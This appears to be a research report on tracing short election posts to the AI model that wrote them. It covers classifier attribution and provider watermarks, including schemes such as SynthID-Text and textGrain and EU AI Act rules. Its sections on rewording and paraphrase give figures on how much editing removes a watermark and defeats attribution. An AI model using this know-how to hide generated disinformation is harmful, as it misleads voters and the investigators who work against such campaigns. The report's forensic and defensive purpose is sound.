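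Modarres and colleagues measured the effect of length more directly. They had GPT-4o-mini reword the answers of their eight models, removed surface cues from the results, and gave the classifier excerpts of various lengths. With 50 words, about the length of an election post, the classifier was right about 22% of the time on excerpts from the beginning or middle of an answer and 27% on excerpts from the end. With full answers, it was right about half the time. Accuracy was higher on text that had not been reworded, but it grew with length in the same way. An excerpt from a long answer also differs from a complete post, which has its own opening and ending.

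None of these studies reports how well a classifier chooses between models on whole posts of under 100 tokens, and a search found no other that does. The closest is *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), which covers texts of 10 to 150 tokens but only tests whether a known model or a person wrote them. Its detection rates levelled off after 20 to 30 tokens for news and stories, and after 50 to 100 for factual answers. The test needs the suspected model's own token probabilities, so it is mainly useful for open models. A positive result also doesn't rule out that a similar model wrote the text.

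### Families and versions

A model family, such as GPT or Claude, contains many versions of different ages and sizes, and the family is easier to recognise than the version. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers to tell apart two models from the same family using full, unedited answers, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

| Pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, small and large | 61% |
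| DeepSeek V4 Flash and its later update | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Mistral Small, January 2025 and version 3.2 | 94% |

When posts are short and there are a dozen possible versions, identifying the exact version probably isn't possible in most cases. Knowing the model family may be enough if the model is closed, because the family shows which company to ask. The family of an open model doesn't show who ran it, since anyone can download and run one.

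Even the family becomes harder to recognise as new versions come out. Ko and colleagues trained classifiers on one version each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, then tested them on later versions, such as GPT-5.6 after training on GPT-5. All the texts were 90 to 220 words long. Some tests also used kinds of text missing from the training data (patent abstracts and forum questions) and added a persona to the instructions, such as "a member of an online Q&A community". Guessing at random among the five families would be right 20% of the time.

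| What changed after training | Four earlier classifiers | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | over 99% | 99.7% |
| Kind of text and persona | about 95% | 98% |
| Model version | 70–72% | 84% |
| All of these | 63–65% | 74% |

The persona and the new kinds of text reduced attribution accuracy only a little on their own. But these personas were one line long, and an operator can do much more by giving the model a real user's past posts to imitate.

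ATLAS's errors were also skewed towards Claude. When everything changed, it attributed 52.5% of Gemini texts and 24.2% of GPT texts to Claude. So if an investigator tested equal numbers of texts from Claude, GPT and Gemini, at most 57% of those labelled "Claude" would be Claude's, even if the classifier identified every Claude text correctly. La Cava and colleagues saw the same pattern with languages missing from the training data, where uncertain classifiers overused one or two labels.

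### Fine-tuning, distillation and rewording

Fine-tuning slightly changes a model's signature. Modarres and colleagues trained two open models further on 1,200 maths problems and then gave them the general prompts again. They varied the strength of the change and tried to distinguish each variant from the original. Averaged over all strengths, accuracy was about 60% for the Llama model and 70% for the Qwen model, where guessing would give 50%. Variants of neighbouring strength were almost impossible to separate. Tuning a model on tweets changes its style much more, since that is the purpose of the tuning. Dawkins and colleagues found that detectors trained on untuned models were close to guessing on tweets from tuned ones. This suggests that tuning would also make a model's signature harder to recognise, but they did not test that.

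Findings on distillation, which means training a "student" model on the output of a "teacher", seem contradictory at first. Modarres and colleagues could distinguish three students from their teachers with 75%, 78% and 99.6% accuracy. Ko and colleagues tested six other students, whose teachers were GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and found that ATLAS attributed between 63% and 94% of each student's texts to the teacher's family.

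A classifier can learn to distinguish a student model from its teacher, the model whose output the student was trained on, if it has samples from both. If it has samples only from the teacher, it will tend to attribute the student's texts to the teacher as the closest match. Anyone can train an open model on the output of a commercial one, so a post that looks like Claude's may come from a model that Anthropic has never run.

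When a second model rewords a text, its "source" could mean either the model that supplied the content or the one that produced the wording. Modarres and colleagues counted the first model as the correct answer. Their classifier still identified it 72% of the time after GPT-4o-mini fully reworded the answers, down from 81%. Removing surface cues as well reduced this to 56%. Some of the first model's choices evidently survive rewording, at least in long answers.

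A model is much harder to identify when it rewords human text. In tests by Modarres and colleagues, a classifier trained only on other sets of prompts identified the source of 95% of answers that gave arguments or advice, but only 36% of answers that rewrote a given passage. Ko and colleagues got a similar result on *OpenTuringBench* (2025), a collection of texts by seven open models. When the models revised or continued human writing, ATLAS identified the right one 42% of the time, while the four earlier classifiers did so 27% to 32% of the time. Operators can therefore make both detection and attribution harder by having a chatbot reword real people's posts.

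### When the true model is not on the list

Nearly all of these scores come from closed-set tests, in which the true source is always one of the candidates. An investigator usually faces an open set, in which the true source may not be a candidate. Hundreds of language models, including private ones, could have written an election post, and no classifier covers them all. An ordinary classifier's probabilities sum to 100% over its candidates, so it names one of them even when the true source isn't among them.

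Ko and colleagues found that a classifier can consistently attribute texts to the wrong model when it wasn't trained on the right one. They trained ATLAS only on texts from GPT, Claude and Gemini, then tested it on texts from other companies' models. It attributed 94% of the texts from MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo to Claude, along with 85% of those from Kimi-K2.6 and 85% of those from GLM 5.2. It attributed 91% of the texts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. These models may have learned from the others' output, or they may resemble them for another reason, such as similar training data. If Kimi had written the 20 election posts and the rate held for short texts, about 17 would be labelled "Claude", and pooling the results would make the investigator more confident in the wrong answer.

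The standard way to handle text from a model outside the training set is to let the classifier answer "unknown" when its confidence doesn't exceed a threshold. *MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested this on machine-written books averaging 59,000 words. It trained classifiers on four models, left out a fifth, and counted "unknown" as the correct answer for the fifth model's books. Performance mostly fell more for a missing model than for an unfamiliar genre. With more training books, one classifier did worse on this test in Italian, Chinese and English, probably because it became overconfident. These errors occurred with whole books, so a shortage of text can't explain them.

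The option to reject a text also works least well for the models that are easiest to confuse. Ko and colleagues let ATLAS reject a text if none of its adjusted versions of an open model predicted the text better than the original did. ATLAS rejected 68% and 75% of texts from Falcon3 and Granite, two models with no reported link to the three families, but at most 0.4% of texts from each of the commercial models that resembled Claude or GPT.

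### Ten candidates and the election account

Suppose a classifier identifies which of ten models wrote a short post with 60% accuracy, far above the 10% expected from guessing. If its errors are spread evenly, it labels a post from any other model "model A" about 4.4% of the time. That label is then about 13.5 times as likely on a post A wrote as on a post from one of the other nine. If all ten models write equal numbers of posts, the label is 60% likely to be right. If A writes only 2% of the posts, the label is about 22% likely to be right.

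We now assume that half the posts come from models outside the ten and that the classifier can answer "unknown." We also assume that it names a model for 40% of the posts from listed models, getting 80% of those right, and for 30% of the posts from unlisted models. The table gives the results for 200 posts.

| Setting | Posts given a name | Correct names | Share of names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
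| All from the ten models, no "unknown" option | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Half from other models, no "unknown" option | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All from the ten models, with "unknown" | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| Half from other models, with "unknown" | 70 | 32 | 46% |

The option makes names more reliable but loses almost half of the correct ones. When many posts come from unlisted models, most names are still wrong.

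An account with 20 posts gives the investigator more evidence. If the source is one of the ten candidates, the classifier is 60% accurate and its errors are independent, about 12 posts will get the right label and about one will get each of the others, so the right model will come first more than 99% of the time. But at 25% accuracy with eight candidates, close to what Modarres and colleagues found for reworded 50-word excerpts, the right model would get more labels than any other only about half the time. Adding up the classifier's probabilities for each model would use the evidence better than counting labels.

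Some of the posts may also come from another model or a person. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for whether most samples in a set come from one chosen model. The researchers tried it on computer code, with samples from a second model mixed in, so its accuracy on posts is unknown.

For the election account, the investigator should build a new comparison set by having current versions of each candidate model write 45-word election posts, some with personas and some by rewording human posts, and grouping the posts into accounts of 20. They should also leave some models out of the training data to measure how often the classifier wrongly names a listed model for accounts run with an unlisted one. The number of omitted models matters more here than the number of posts. If the classifier correctly returns "unknown" for all of ten omitted models, it could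 still wrongly name a listed model for as many as 26% of unlisted models. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 omitted models without a mistake.

If the operator gave an ordinary chatbot a topic and a stance, and that chatbot's current version is on the list, the test may well find the right family. If the operator used a tuned model or had a chatbot reword real posts, the right result is probably "unknown". Even in the first case, the investigator could report only that the posts resemble one family more than the others compared. That would not establish that the family's provider generated them, but it would suggest which provider to ask first.

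## Checking a post for a provider's watermark

If the style of the 20 election posts points to a particular model family, the investigator can ask whether the provider watermarks its output. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that only someone with the provider's secret key can test for. The pattern doesn't depend on writing style, so a person who happens to write like a chatbot is no more likely than anyone else to be wrongly flagged. But a 60-token post contains very little of the pattern, and each test covers only one key.

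### How a key leaves a pattern

When a language model writes, software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), both "overcast" and "grey" are likely after "The weather today was cold and", and the choice hardly matters to the reader. Watermarking software replaces the random number generator with a formula that takes the secret key and the last few words as input. The formula's output looks random but is always the same for the same input, so anyone with the key can run the formula on the published text and check whether the words fit its output more closely than expected by chance. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice, so that the game looks normal but someone who knows pi can check the moves against it.

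The simplest version is the green-list scheme, published in 2023. For each new token, the formula randomly splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, with 25% of all tokens on the green list in this example. The software multiplies the probability of every green token by a fixed factor, rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%, and draws the token. The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model, to rebuild each list and count the green tokens. In text written without the key, about 25% of the tokens will be green.

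Where many words are possible, a factor of 1.6 raises the green share from 25% to about 35%, and a factor of 7.4 raises it to about 71%. A larger factor makes the pattern easier to find but also pushes the model towards words it would otherwise use less often.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a scheme in 2022 that avoids this bias. The formula gives each candidate token i a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. The software picks the token with the highest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ), where pᵢ is the model's probability for token i.

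| Candidate | Probability p | Keyed number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| grey | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| damp | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.35 |

Here "grey" is chosen. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is chosen exactly as often as it would be in an ordinary draw. The detector recomputes r for each published token and adds up −ln(1 − r), to which "grey" contributes 1.6. The terms average 1 in unrelated text and more in watermarked text, because tokens with a high r tend to be chosen. The drawback is that the key and the preceding words fully determine each choice, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer.

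SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, chooses each word through a tournament. The software draws a group of candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times, and pairs them off. In each round, the formula gives every candidate a new score of 0 or 1. The higher score in each pair advances, with ties settled by a coin flip, and the final winner goes into the text. A literal tournament of 30 rounds would need about a billion candidates, so the software calculates each word's chance of winning directly. The detector averages the scores of the published words over all rounds, which gives about 0.5 for unrelated text and a higher number for watermarked text.

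OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, deliberately leaves part of each word choice to ordinary chance. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee explain in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) that the key sorts the vocabulary into blocks and gives each block random scores. The software then favours high-scoring blocks, but only within an "entropy budget", which limits how much of the randomness in each choice the key may use up. Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's technical report on the scheme, gives a simplified example in a Chinese newspaper article, 樊's *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (2026). Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of all keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average across keys is still 50%.

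### Why predictable text carries little signal

All of these schemes depend on the model having more than one suitable next word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right next word is "Mathematica", so no key can influence it. Anthropic gives "2 + 2 =" as another example.

In Aaronson's scheme, the average value of −ln(1 − r) depends on how probable the chosen token was. It is 1 for a token that was certain, the same as in unrelated text, 1.5 for a token with a probability of 50%, and 2.9 for one with a probability of 10%. SynthID-Text behaves similarly. If two words are equally likely, the winner of the first round has an average score of 0.625. If one of them has a 95% probability, the two candidates in a match are usually the same word, and the average is only 0.524.

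*EntroBench* (Qin, Tu and colleagues) compared eight watermarking methods on seven tasks at three levels of predictability and found that none worked consistently well across the levels. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) singles out computer code as especially hard to mark. The wording of an election post is much less constrained than code, but the candidate's name, the date of the vote and the campaign slogan are largely fixed. A chatbot that lightly corrects somebody's draft has even less choice of words.

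### Counting green words

The green-list scheme makes the effect of length easy to calculate. Suppose a text has n tokens and G of them are green. Chance alone would make 0.25n of them green, with a standard deviation of √(0.1875n), where 0.1875 is 0.25 × 0.75. The test score is the number of standard deviations by which the text exceeds the expected count:

z = (G − 0.25n) / √(0.1875n)

The table shows what happens if the watermark raises the green share to 35%.

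| Text | Tokens | Green by chance | Green found | z | Chance of such a score without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One election post | 60 | 15 | 21 | 1.8 | about 4% |
| A longer passage | 200 | 50 | 70 | 3.3 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| All 20 posts | 1,200 | 300 | 420 | 8.0 | under 1 in 100 trillion |

The normal approximation used here slightly understates the chances for the two shorter texts. The exact chances are about 5% for the single post and about 1 in 1,000 for the 200-token passage.

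At a false-positive rate of 1%, a 60-token post needs at least 24 green tokens, the ones the watermark favors, to be flagged. If watermarked posts average 35% green tokens, about a quarter of them reach that threshold. Flagging 80% of them at the same false-positive rate requires about 200 tokens per post. A stronger watermark that multiplied the odds of green tokens by 7.4 would give a single 60-token post a z-score of about 8, provided the model had many plausible choices for every token. But providers evidently don't want to distort their models' writing that much, and many tokens in real posts have no plausible alternatives.

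### Pooling 20 posts

Pooling posts works better for watermarks than for detectors because an author's style is unrelated to which words the watermark key favours. The errors are therefore close to independent, and the z-score grows with the square root of the number of tokens.

This assumes that the posts don't repeat each other. If the same words come up again after the same preceding words, the formula gives the same result, so copies of a phrase add no evidence. Suppose a human author ends every post with the same six-token slogan. About one such slogan in 200 will have at least five green tokens by chance. If it has exactly five, and the test counts all 20 copies, the account will have about 370 green tokens instead of the 300 expected by chance, and its z will be 4.7. Scoring each distinct combination of a token and its preceding words only once avoids this problem.

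Pooling also assumes that one key marked all the posts. If the watermarked model wrote 10 of the 20 and a person wrote the rest, z is about 4 instead of 8. If it wrote 5, z is about 2, little better than for a single watermarked post. An investigator has to choose which posts to pool before seeing their scores, because some posts score high by luck, and a high z would mean much less if only the top scorers were tested.

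Joining the posts into one text loses a little evidence. If the formula uses the four preceding tokens, the detector can't recompute the choices for the first four tokens of each post, because the words before them are missing. That affects 80 of the account's 1,200 tokens. Leaving these tokens out lowers z from 8 to about 7.7, and including them lowers it to about 7.5.

### How much text any detector needs

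A better test could catch more watermarked posts, but there are proved limits. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee derived one for textGrain and compared it with an earlier result for Aaronson's scheme. Both limits depend on ε, the share of tokens that still carry the watermark after someone has edited the text or mixed it with other writing, and Δ, the probability that the next token is not the most likely one, which measures how much choice the model has. The number of tokens needed grows in proportion to 1/(ε²Δ) for Aaronson's scheme and 1/(ε²Δ²) for the basic form of textGrain. If the text is far shorter than that, no test can do much better than guessing.

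Both schemes therefore need four times as much text if half the watermark is gone. For more predictable text, where Δ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, Aaronson's scheme needs 5 times as many tokens and textGrain needs 25 times as many. The results describe how the requirement grows for long texts, so they don't give a minimum number of tokens for a post.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also show that, if the formula uses a fixed number of score columns, the simple detector in OpenAI's report, which adds up a score for each token, succeeds wherever any detector could. However, its rate of missed watermarks doesn't fall as quickly as possible as the text gets longer, so they propose a test whose rate does.

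Information theory gives a minimum that applies even to short texts. The measure is bits, where an even choice between two words is worth one bit. A test that catches 80% of watermarked texts and wrongly flags 1% of others needs the key to have determined at least

0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.01) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.99) ≈ 4.6 bits

of the text. If the tokens of an election post offer one bit of choice each, on average, the post has 60 bits in total. An Aaronson-style scheme, which lets the key settle every choice, has far more than it needs. A scheme with an entropy budget of 10% has at most 6 bits to work with, which is barely enough, and one with a budget of 5% has 3 bits and can't reach those error rates with any detector. Twenty posts have 20 times as much. So short posts are hard to test largely because providers choose to leave most of the randomness alone.

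### Which providers mark their text

As of December 2026, the three largest American providers all watermark some text, but the public cannot test a post for any of their watermarks.

| Provider | Method | Where it marks text | Who can test a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | 19 listed Claude models, worldwide | Approved organisations |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; elsewhere only if a business customer turns it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
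| Google | SynthID-Text | The Gemini app and the Gemini programming interface | Nobody outside Google |

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that mark their text, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The list covers Claude's own apps, the programming interface (API) through which businesses use the model, and cloud services such as Amazon's. Six of the older models, including Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, may not mark text reliably if the user changes the settings that control how random the word choice is, which an operator can easily do through the API. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, open to regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and certain other groups.

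OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* announced the textGrain watermark on 5 October 2026, with an accompanying technical report. *TextSeal2* (2026), a paper on a rival method, already cites the report. OpenAI promised to add details to the report later and to release the technology as open source, according to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026). The company planned to introduce the watermark for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU over the following weeks. API customers anywhere can turn it on for some models, but it is off by default.

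OpenAI also reported that, at a target false-positive rate of 1%, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. Detection rates for mathematics were substantially lower. OpenAI warns that good results under ideal conditions don't guarantee reliable detection in everyday use, and rewording in particular removes much of the mark.

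If the score grows with the square root of length, as in the green-list example, a detection rate of 80% at 200 tokens implies about 28% at 60 tokens. The same rule gives 98% at 400 tokens, slightly above the 95% that OpenAI measured, probably because some passages give the model less choice than others. The 28% is therefore a rough guess for unedited posts.

Google's practice is harder to establish. A small game developer who had to document compliance with EU law asked about it on Google's developer forum, in a thread titled *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* The first reply was that text from the API carries no watermark. According to a correction posted in August 2026, it does carry SynthID, as does text from Google AI Studio, the company's website for trying out its models. According to a later reply, Google doesn't publish when it began marking each model's text.

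That reply also confirms that outsiders have no tool for checking text from Gemini. Google's SynthID Detector handles images, video and audio. The open-source version of the text detector works only for people who run a model themselves with their own key. Google is developing a text-checking service for its cloud customers but has not announced a release date, so for now an investigator who suspects Gemini wrote a post can only ask Google.

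*Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Aaronson, who invented one of the methods, told EUobserver he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public has no effective way to detect the marks.

### What EU law requires

Providers began marking text largely because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Paragraph 2 requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to make their output detectable as AI-generated in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. This requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the timetable to give older systems until 2 December 2026.

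The European Commission published its Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content on 10 June 2026. The code describes how to comply, and signing it is voluntary, according to the Commission's page of the same name. Anthropic counts around 190 signatories, and Massin (2026) announced Google's signature in July in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*.

The Code calls for two layers of marking on most content, such as a watermark and signed metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, providers must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens but need not mark shorter text, such as a 60-token election post. OpenAI's test results suggest a reason for the limit, since its detector missed one in five watermarked psychology passages even at 200 tokens.

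Short posts can still be watermarked despite the exemption. Anthropic watermarks all text from the models on its list, whatever the length. Also, an operator who asks a chatbot for 20 posts in a single answer gets a text of about 1,200 tokens, which falls under the Code's rule. If the operator then publishes the posts one at a time, each contains part of the watermark pattern.

The Code also requires providers to offer a way to detect their marks, in principle free of charge. But according to the law firm PLMJ, only specialists will have access to detection for watermarks in free-form text. Fact-checkers, journalists, law enforcement and independent researchers are among the groups entitled to free access without volume limits, so most people who would investigate an election account could qualify.

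By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detection systems work together. Freshfields lists several options, including a common interface that routes a query to the right detector and a shared detector that a group of providers would run. The investigator could then check the posts against many providers at once. Until that happens, each provider requires a separate application.

The operator has a separate obligation under Article 50(4). Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An operator trying to pass off 20 generated posts as a voter's opinions is unlikely to comply.

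### What a positive result means

A positive result is evidence that the provider's model processed the text at some point, but it doesn't show that the model composed it. Anthropic says its test cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Claude's translations carry the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. If a voter wrote 20 posts in Polish and had Claude translate them into English, the translations would test positive even though the opinions, arguments and facts were all the voter's own.

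It is less clear whether a detector will find a watermark in a proofread post. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, criticises Anthropic for marking proofread text, which the AI Act exempts. Anthropic replies that a light edit leaves Claude few words to choose, often too few for its detector to register. That is almost certainly true of a 45-word post with two corrected commas and a new verb. But a request to "make this sound better" could change most of the words, and the detector could not distinguish the result from a post that Claude wrote from scratch.

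For a single post, the test's error rates matter as much as what a positive result means. A test that catches 28% of watermarked posts and wrongly flags 1% of others has a likelihood ratio of 28. If 2% of the posts under examination came from that provider's watermarked models, a flagged post would have only a 36% chance of being one of them. For the whole account, a z-score of 8 makes chance an implausible explanation at any realistic base rate, so the remaining doubt is about how the person used the model.

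Neither Anthropic's mark nor OpenAI's detector identifies the user, so even a z of 8 would not name the operator.

### What a negative result means

A negative result for a single post is very weak evidence that the post didn't come from the provider's marked models. At the same error rates, 72% of posts from those models would test negative, as would 99% of other posts, so a negative result lowers the odds that the post came from those models by only about a quarter.

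A negative result for all 20 posts is more informative, because a z near 0 would be very unlikely if Claude Fable 5.2 had written them and nobody had edited them. But the operator could still have reworded the posts, or used ChatGPT outside the EU, where its text carries no mark by default.

Whoever made the post could also have used an open model. Someone who runs one on their own computer can leave out the watermark. Companies that host open models for customers may add a watermark, but Hof (2026) points out in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* that each would have its own key. If a hundred companies offer the same DeepSeek model, checking a post would mean asking all hundred.

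Testing a post against a hundred keys also raises the chance of a false positive. If each test has a false-positive rate of 1%, a post that no model wrote has a 63% chance of testing positive for at least one key. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each test needs a rate of about 0.01%. In the green-list example, that raises the text needed to catch 80% of watermarked passages from about 200 tokens to about 400. A single post is too short, but the account as a whole has enough text.

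For the election account, then, the result depends mainly on which service the operator used.

| Who or what produced the 20 posts | Probable result for the pooled posts |
|---|---|
| A listed Claude model, given a topic and a stance | Positive for Anthropic's key |
| ChatGPT, in the EU after the rollout | Positive for OpenAI's key |
| ChatGPT, outside the EU | Negative |
| Gemini | Probably marked, but only Google can check |
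| An open model on the operator's own computer | Negative for every key |
| A person, with Claude as translator | Positive for Anthropic's key |

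## Whether a watermark survives editing and paraphrase

Those results are for posts that the operator published exactly as the model wrote them. But an operator may cut a sentence, swap some phrases, or have a second chatbot reword the post. Watermarks usually survive a few small changes to a long text, but thorough rewording removes most of the pattern. Even moderate editing of a 60-token post leaves almost nothing to test.

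### Why one changed word costs several

The watermarking formula takes the key and a few preceding tokens as input. Replacing a token removes its evidence of the watermark, because the new token was chosen without the key. The next few tokens lose their evidence too, because the detector now puts different preceding tokens into the formula, gets unrelated numbers, and finds no more agreement than chance would produce. If the formula uses four preceding tokens, one replacement removes the evidence from five tokens. Deleting, inserting or moving words does similar damage around each change.

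A token keeps its evidence only when it and the h preceding tokens used in the watermark's formula are unchanged. If edits replace a share r of tokens at random, the share of tokens that keep their evidence is (1 − r)^(h+1).

| Tokens replaced | Evidence left, 1 preceding token | 2 preceding tokens | 4 preceding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 86% | 77% |
| 15% | 72% | 61% | 44% |
| 25% | 56% | 42% | 24% |
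| 50% | 25% | 13% | 3% |

Edits in one place damage a watermark much less than edits spread through the text. If a voter keeps a chatbot's three sentences and adds a fourth, all the evidence remains in the first three.

The amount of text a test needs is proportional to the inverse square of the share of evidence left. It needs nearly six times as much text if 42% of the evidence is left, and about 18 times as much if 24% is left. A mark that takes 200 tokens to find in unedited text would take 1,100 tokens in the first case and 3,600 in the second.

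Providers could base the mark on fewer preceding tokens so that more of it survives, but outsiders could then more easily work out which words the key favours in which contexts and imitate the mark. It may be possible to improve textGrain, OpenAI's scheme, with a smaller trade-off. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee traced its extra weakness after editing to its small, fixed number of score columns. Their alternative uses the same amount of the model's randomness and remains detectable in cases where textGrain doesn't.

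### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about editing

The headline of Rijo's article on OpenAI's October 2026 test results reports that detection falls to 17% once 25% of the words have changed. At the same 1% target false-positive rate, the detector caught about 80% of unedited passages at 200 tokens and 95% at 400.

The headline doesn't give the passage length, but the conclusion is similar for 200 and 400 tokens. Under the square-root rule, a 17% detection rate means that edited passages score about 1.4 standard deviations above unmarked text on average, compared with about 3.2 for unedited passages at 200 tokens and 4.0 at 400. Editing therefore leaves roughly 35% to 43% of the signal, which is close to the prediction in the table for a formula that uses two or three preceding tokens.

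Anthropic has published no comparable numbers. It says that light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely" and that a rewrite replacing every word will. Both statements are very likely true, but most edited posts fall somewhere between light editing and a full rewrite. *Watermarks Without Verification*, a September 2026 review of providers' claims, points out that what counts as removal depends on the length of the passage and the detector's threshold, and Anthropic specifies neither. The review also concludes from earlier research that watermarks survive word-level edits as long as enough marked tokens remain, weaken substantially when a second model paraphrases the text, and don't survive translation.

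The EU Code of Practice requires providers to forbid watermark removal in their terms of service, according to *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Users who remove a mark may therefore be breaking a contract, which gives the provider grounds to act against them but doesn't help anyone find the mark.

### Independent tests on edited and paraphrased text

Small random edits damage a watermark the least. *ByteMark* (2026) marked web-style text with several schemes, then tested deleting 15% of the words at random and, separately, inserting random tokens amounting to 15% of the text. AUC stayed above 0.95 for its own scheme, the green-list scheme, Aaronson's scheme and SynthID-Text. However, if scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.95 means catching only half of the marked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. *ByteMark*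 also warns that a high AUC can coincide with a low detection rate at a low false-positive rate, particularly when the threshold comes from unedited text.

Paraphrase damages watermarks much more than editing does. The broadest evaluation, WaterPark (Liang et al., 2025), tested ten watermarking methods against twelve kinds of alteration on text from three language models. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) cites its main results. SynthID-Text's true-positive rate fell from 0.998 on unedited text to 0.498 after moderate paraphrase and 0.232 after translation. After one pass through ChatGPT, all ten methods were below 0.3. The green-list scheme scored 0.858 on one model's text and 0.334 on another's under the same conditions, so a survival rate measured on one model may be badly wrong for another.

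Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test in *VOW*, using a current model to do the rewording. They compared six research watermarking schemes, including their own, which lets an outsider check that a provider ran its detector honestly. They had a small Qwen model answer general-knowledge questions, altered 500 watermarked answers, and tested how well the detectors told these from 500 unmarked ones, mostly at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%.

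Four of the six schemes still caught over 85% of the watermarked texts after software replaced 30% of the eligible words (nouns, verbs and so on) with synonyms, provided the texts were long enough. None of the six was reliably detectable after GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrased the texts. The VOW scheme caught less than 10% with either paraphraser, whether its formula used one, two or four preceding tokens. The one-token version kept the most signal and the four-token version kept almost none, as the table above would suggest.

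The VOW mark was also much stronger than anything OpenAI has reported. It multiplied the odds of favoured tokens by about 20 and caught 99.4% of unedited 200-token texts at a nominal false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. So a provider can't expect to solve the problem just by strengthening a word-level mark. The six schemes didn't include SynthID-Text, so the WaterPark figures are closer evidence for Claude and Gemini, although they come from 2025 paraphrasers and other models.

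### An experiment on 50-token texts

Tamim and Khan's own experiment, from July 2026, used 50-token texts, slightly shorter than the election posts. The researchers watermarked 30 texts with each of three schemes, using 15 prompts and two random seeds per prompt. A small Qwen model then paraphrased the texts repeatedly, and the researchers kept only the paraphrases that stayed close to the original in meaning.

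| Scheme | Unedited marked texts caught | Paraphrases of caught texts still flagged | Paraphrased human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list | 9 of 30 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 237 |
| Unigram (one fixed green list) | 5 of 30 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 237 |
| SynthID-Text, open-source version | 6 of 30 | 1 of 59 | 10 of 184 |

In the middle column, 199 of 200 paraphrases lost the mark. All 200 come from at most 20 original texts, because the detectors had missed the other 70, so the effective sample is closer to 20 than to 200.

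The detectors missed between 70% and 83% of the marked texts before any editing, probably in large part because of the settings. For the green-list and Unigram schemes, the threshold was a z-score of 4, which about one in 30,000 unmarked texts reaches. Few 50-token texts can reach that score unless the mark is strong. The same Qwen model, which has only 1.5 billion parameters, wrote the texts for both schemes, so they are weak evidence about the writing of a large commercial model.

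The SynthID-Text detector had the opposite problem, flagging some short human texts by chance. Unrelated text scores about 0.5 on average, and the threshold was only 0.53 regardless of length. Ten human texts exceeded it, including a standard typing-test sentence. Of the 30 marked texts, 24 scored in a band around 0.5 that the detector labels "uncertain", and moving the threshold by 10% changed 94% of the verdicts. At these settings, a flag had a likelihood ratio of only about 3.7, compared with a rough estimate of 28 for OpenAI's detector on an unedited election post.

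The researchers tested no deployed system and say they can't draw conclusions about Google's own detector. Their results are too limited to settle the study's main question, whether courts should admit watermark evidence. For short posts, though, the results agree with the theory. At 50 tokens the watermark is usually hard to detect even in the original wording, and paraphrasing removes what is left of it.

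### Marks tied to meaning

A provider could put the watermark in a post's meaning rather than its wording, since the meaning can survive a paraphrase. Two 2026 schemes do this in different ways.

SAMark works on whole sentences. An embedding model represents each sentence's meaning as a point in space. The secret key defines two lines that divide this space into four regions, and the software picks one region at random for each answer. The language model then drafts 64 candidates for every sentence, and the software discards repetitive ones and those outside the region. From the rest, it favours sentences far from the borders, because a small change in meaning might move a sentence near a border into another region. The detector computes the same points and tests whether the sentences of a text keep landing on the same side of each line. It doesn't need the preceding words or the order of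 the sentences.

Huo, Qu and colleagues (*SAMARK*, 2026) tested the scheme on 500 samples of each of two kinds of text. The table gives the share of watermarked texts detected at a 1% false-positive rate after a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote them and GPT-4.1-mini altered them.

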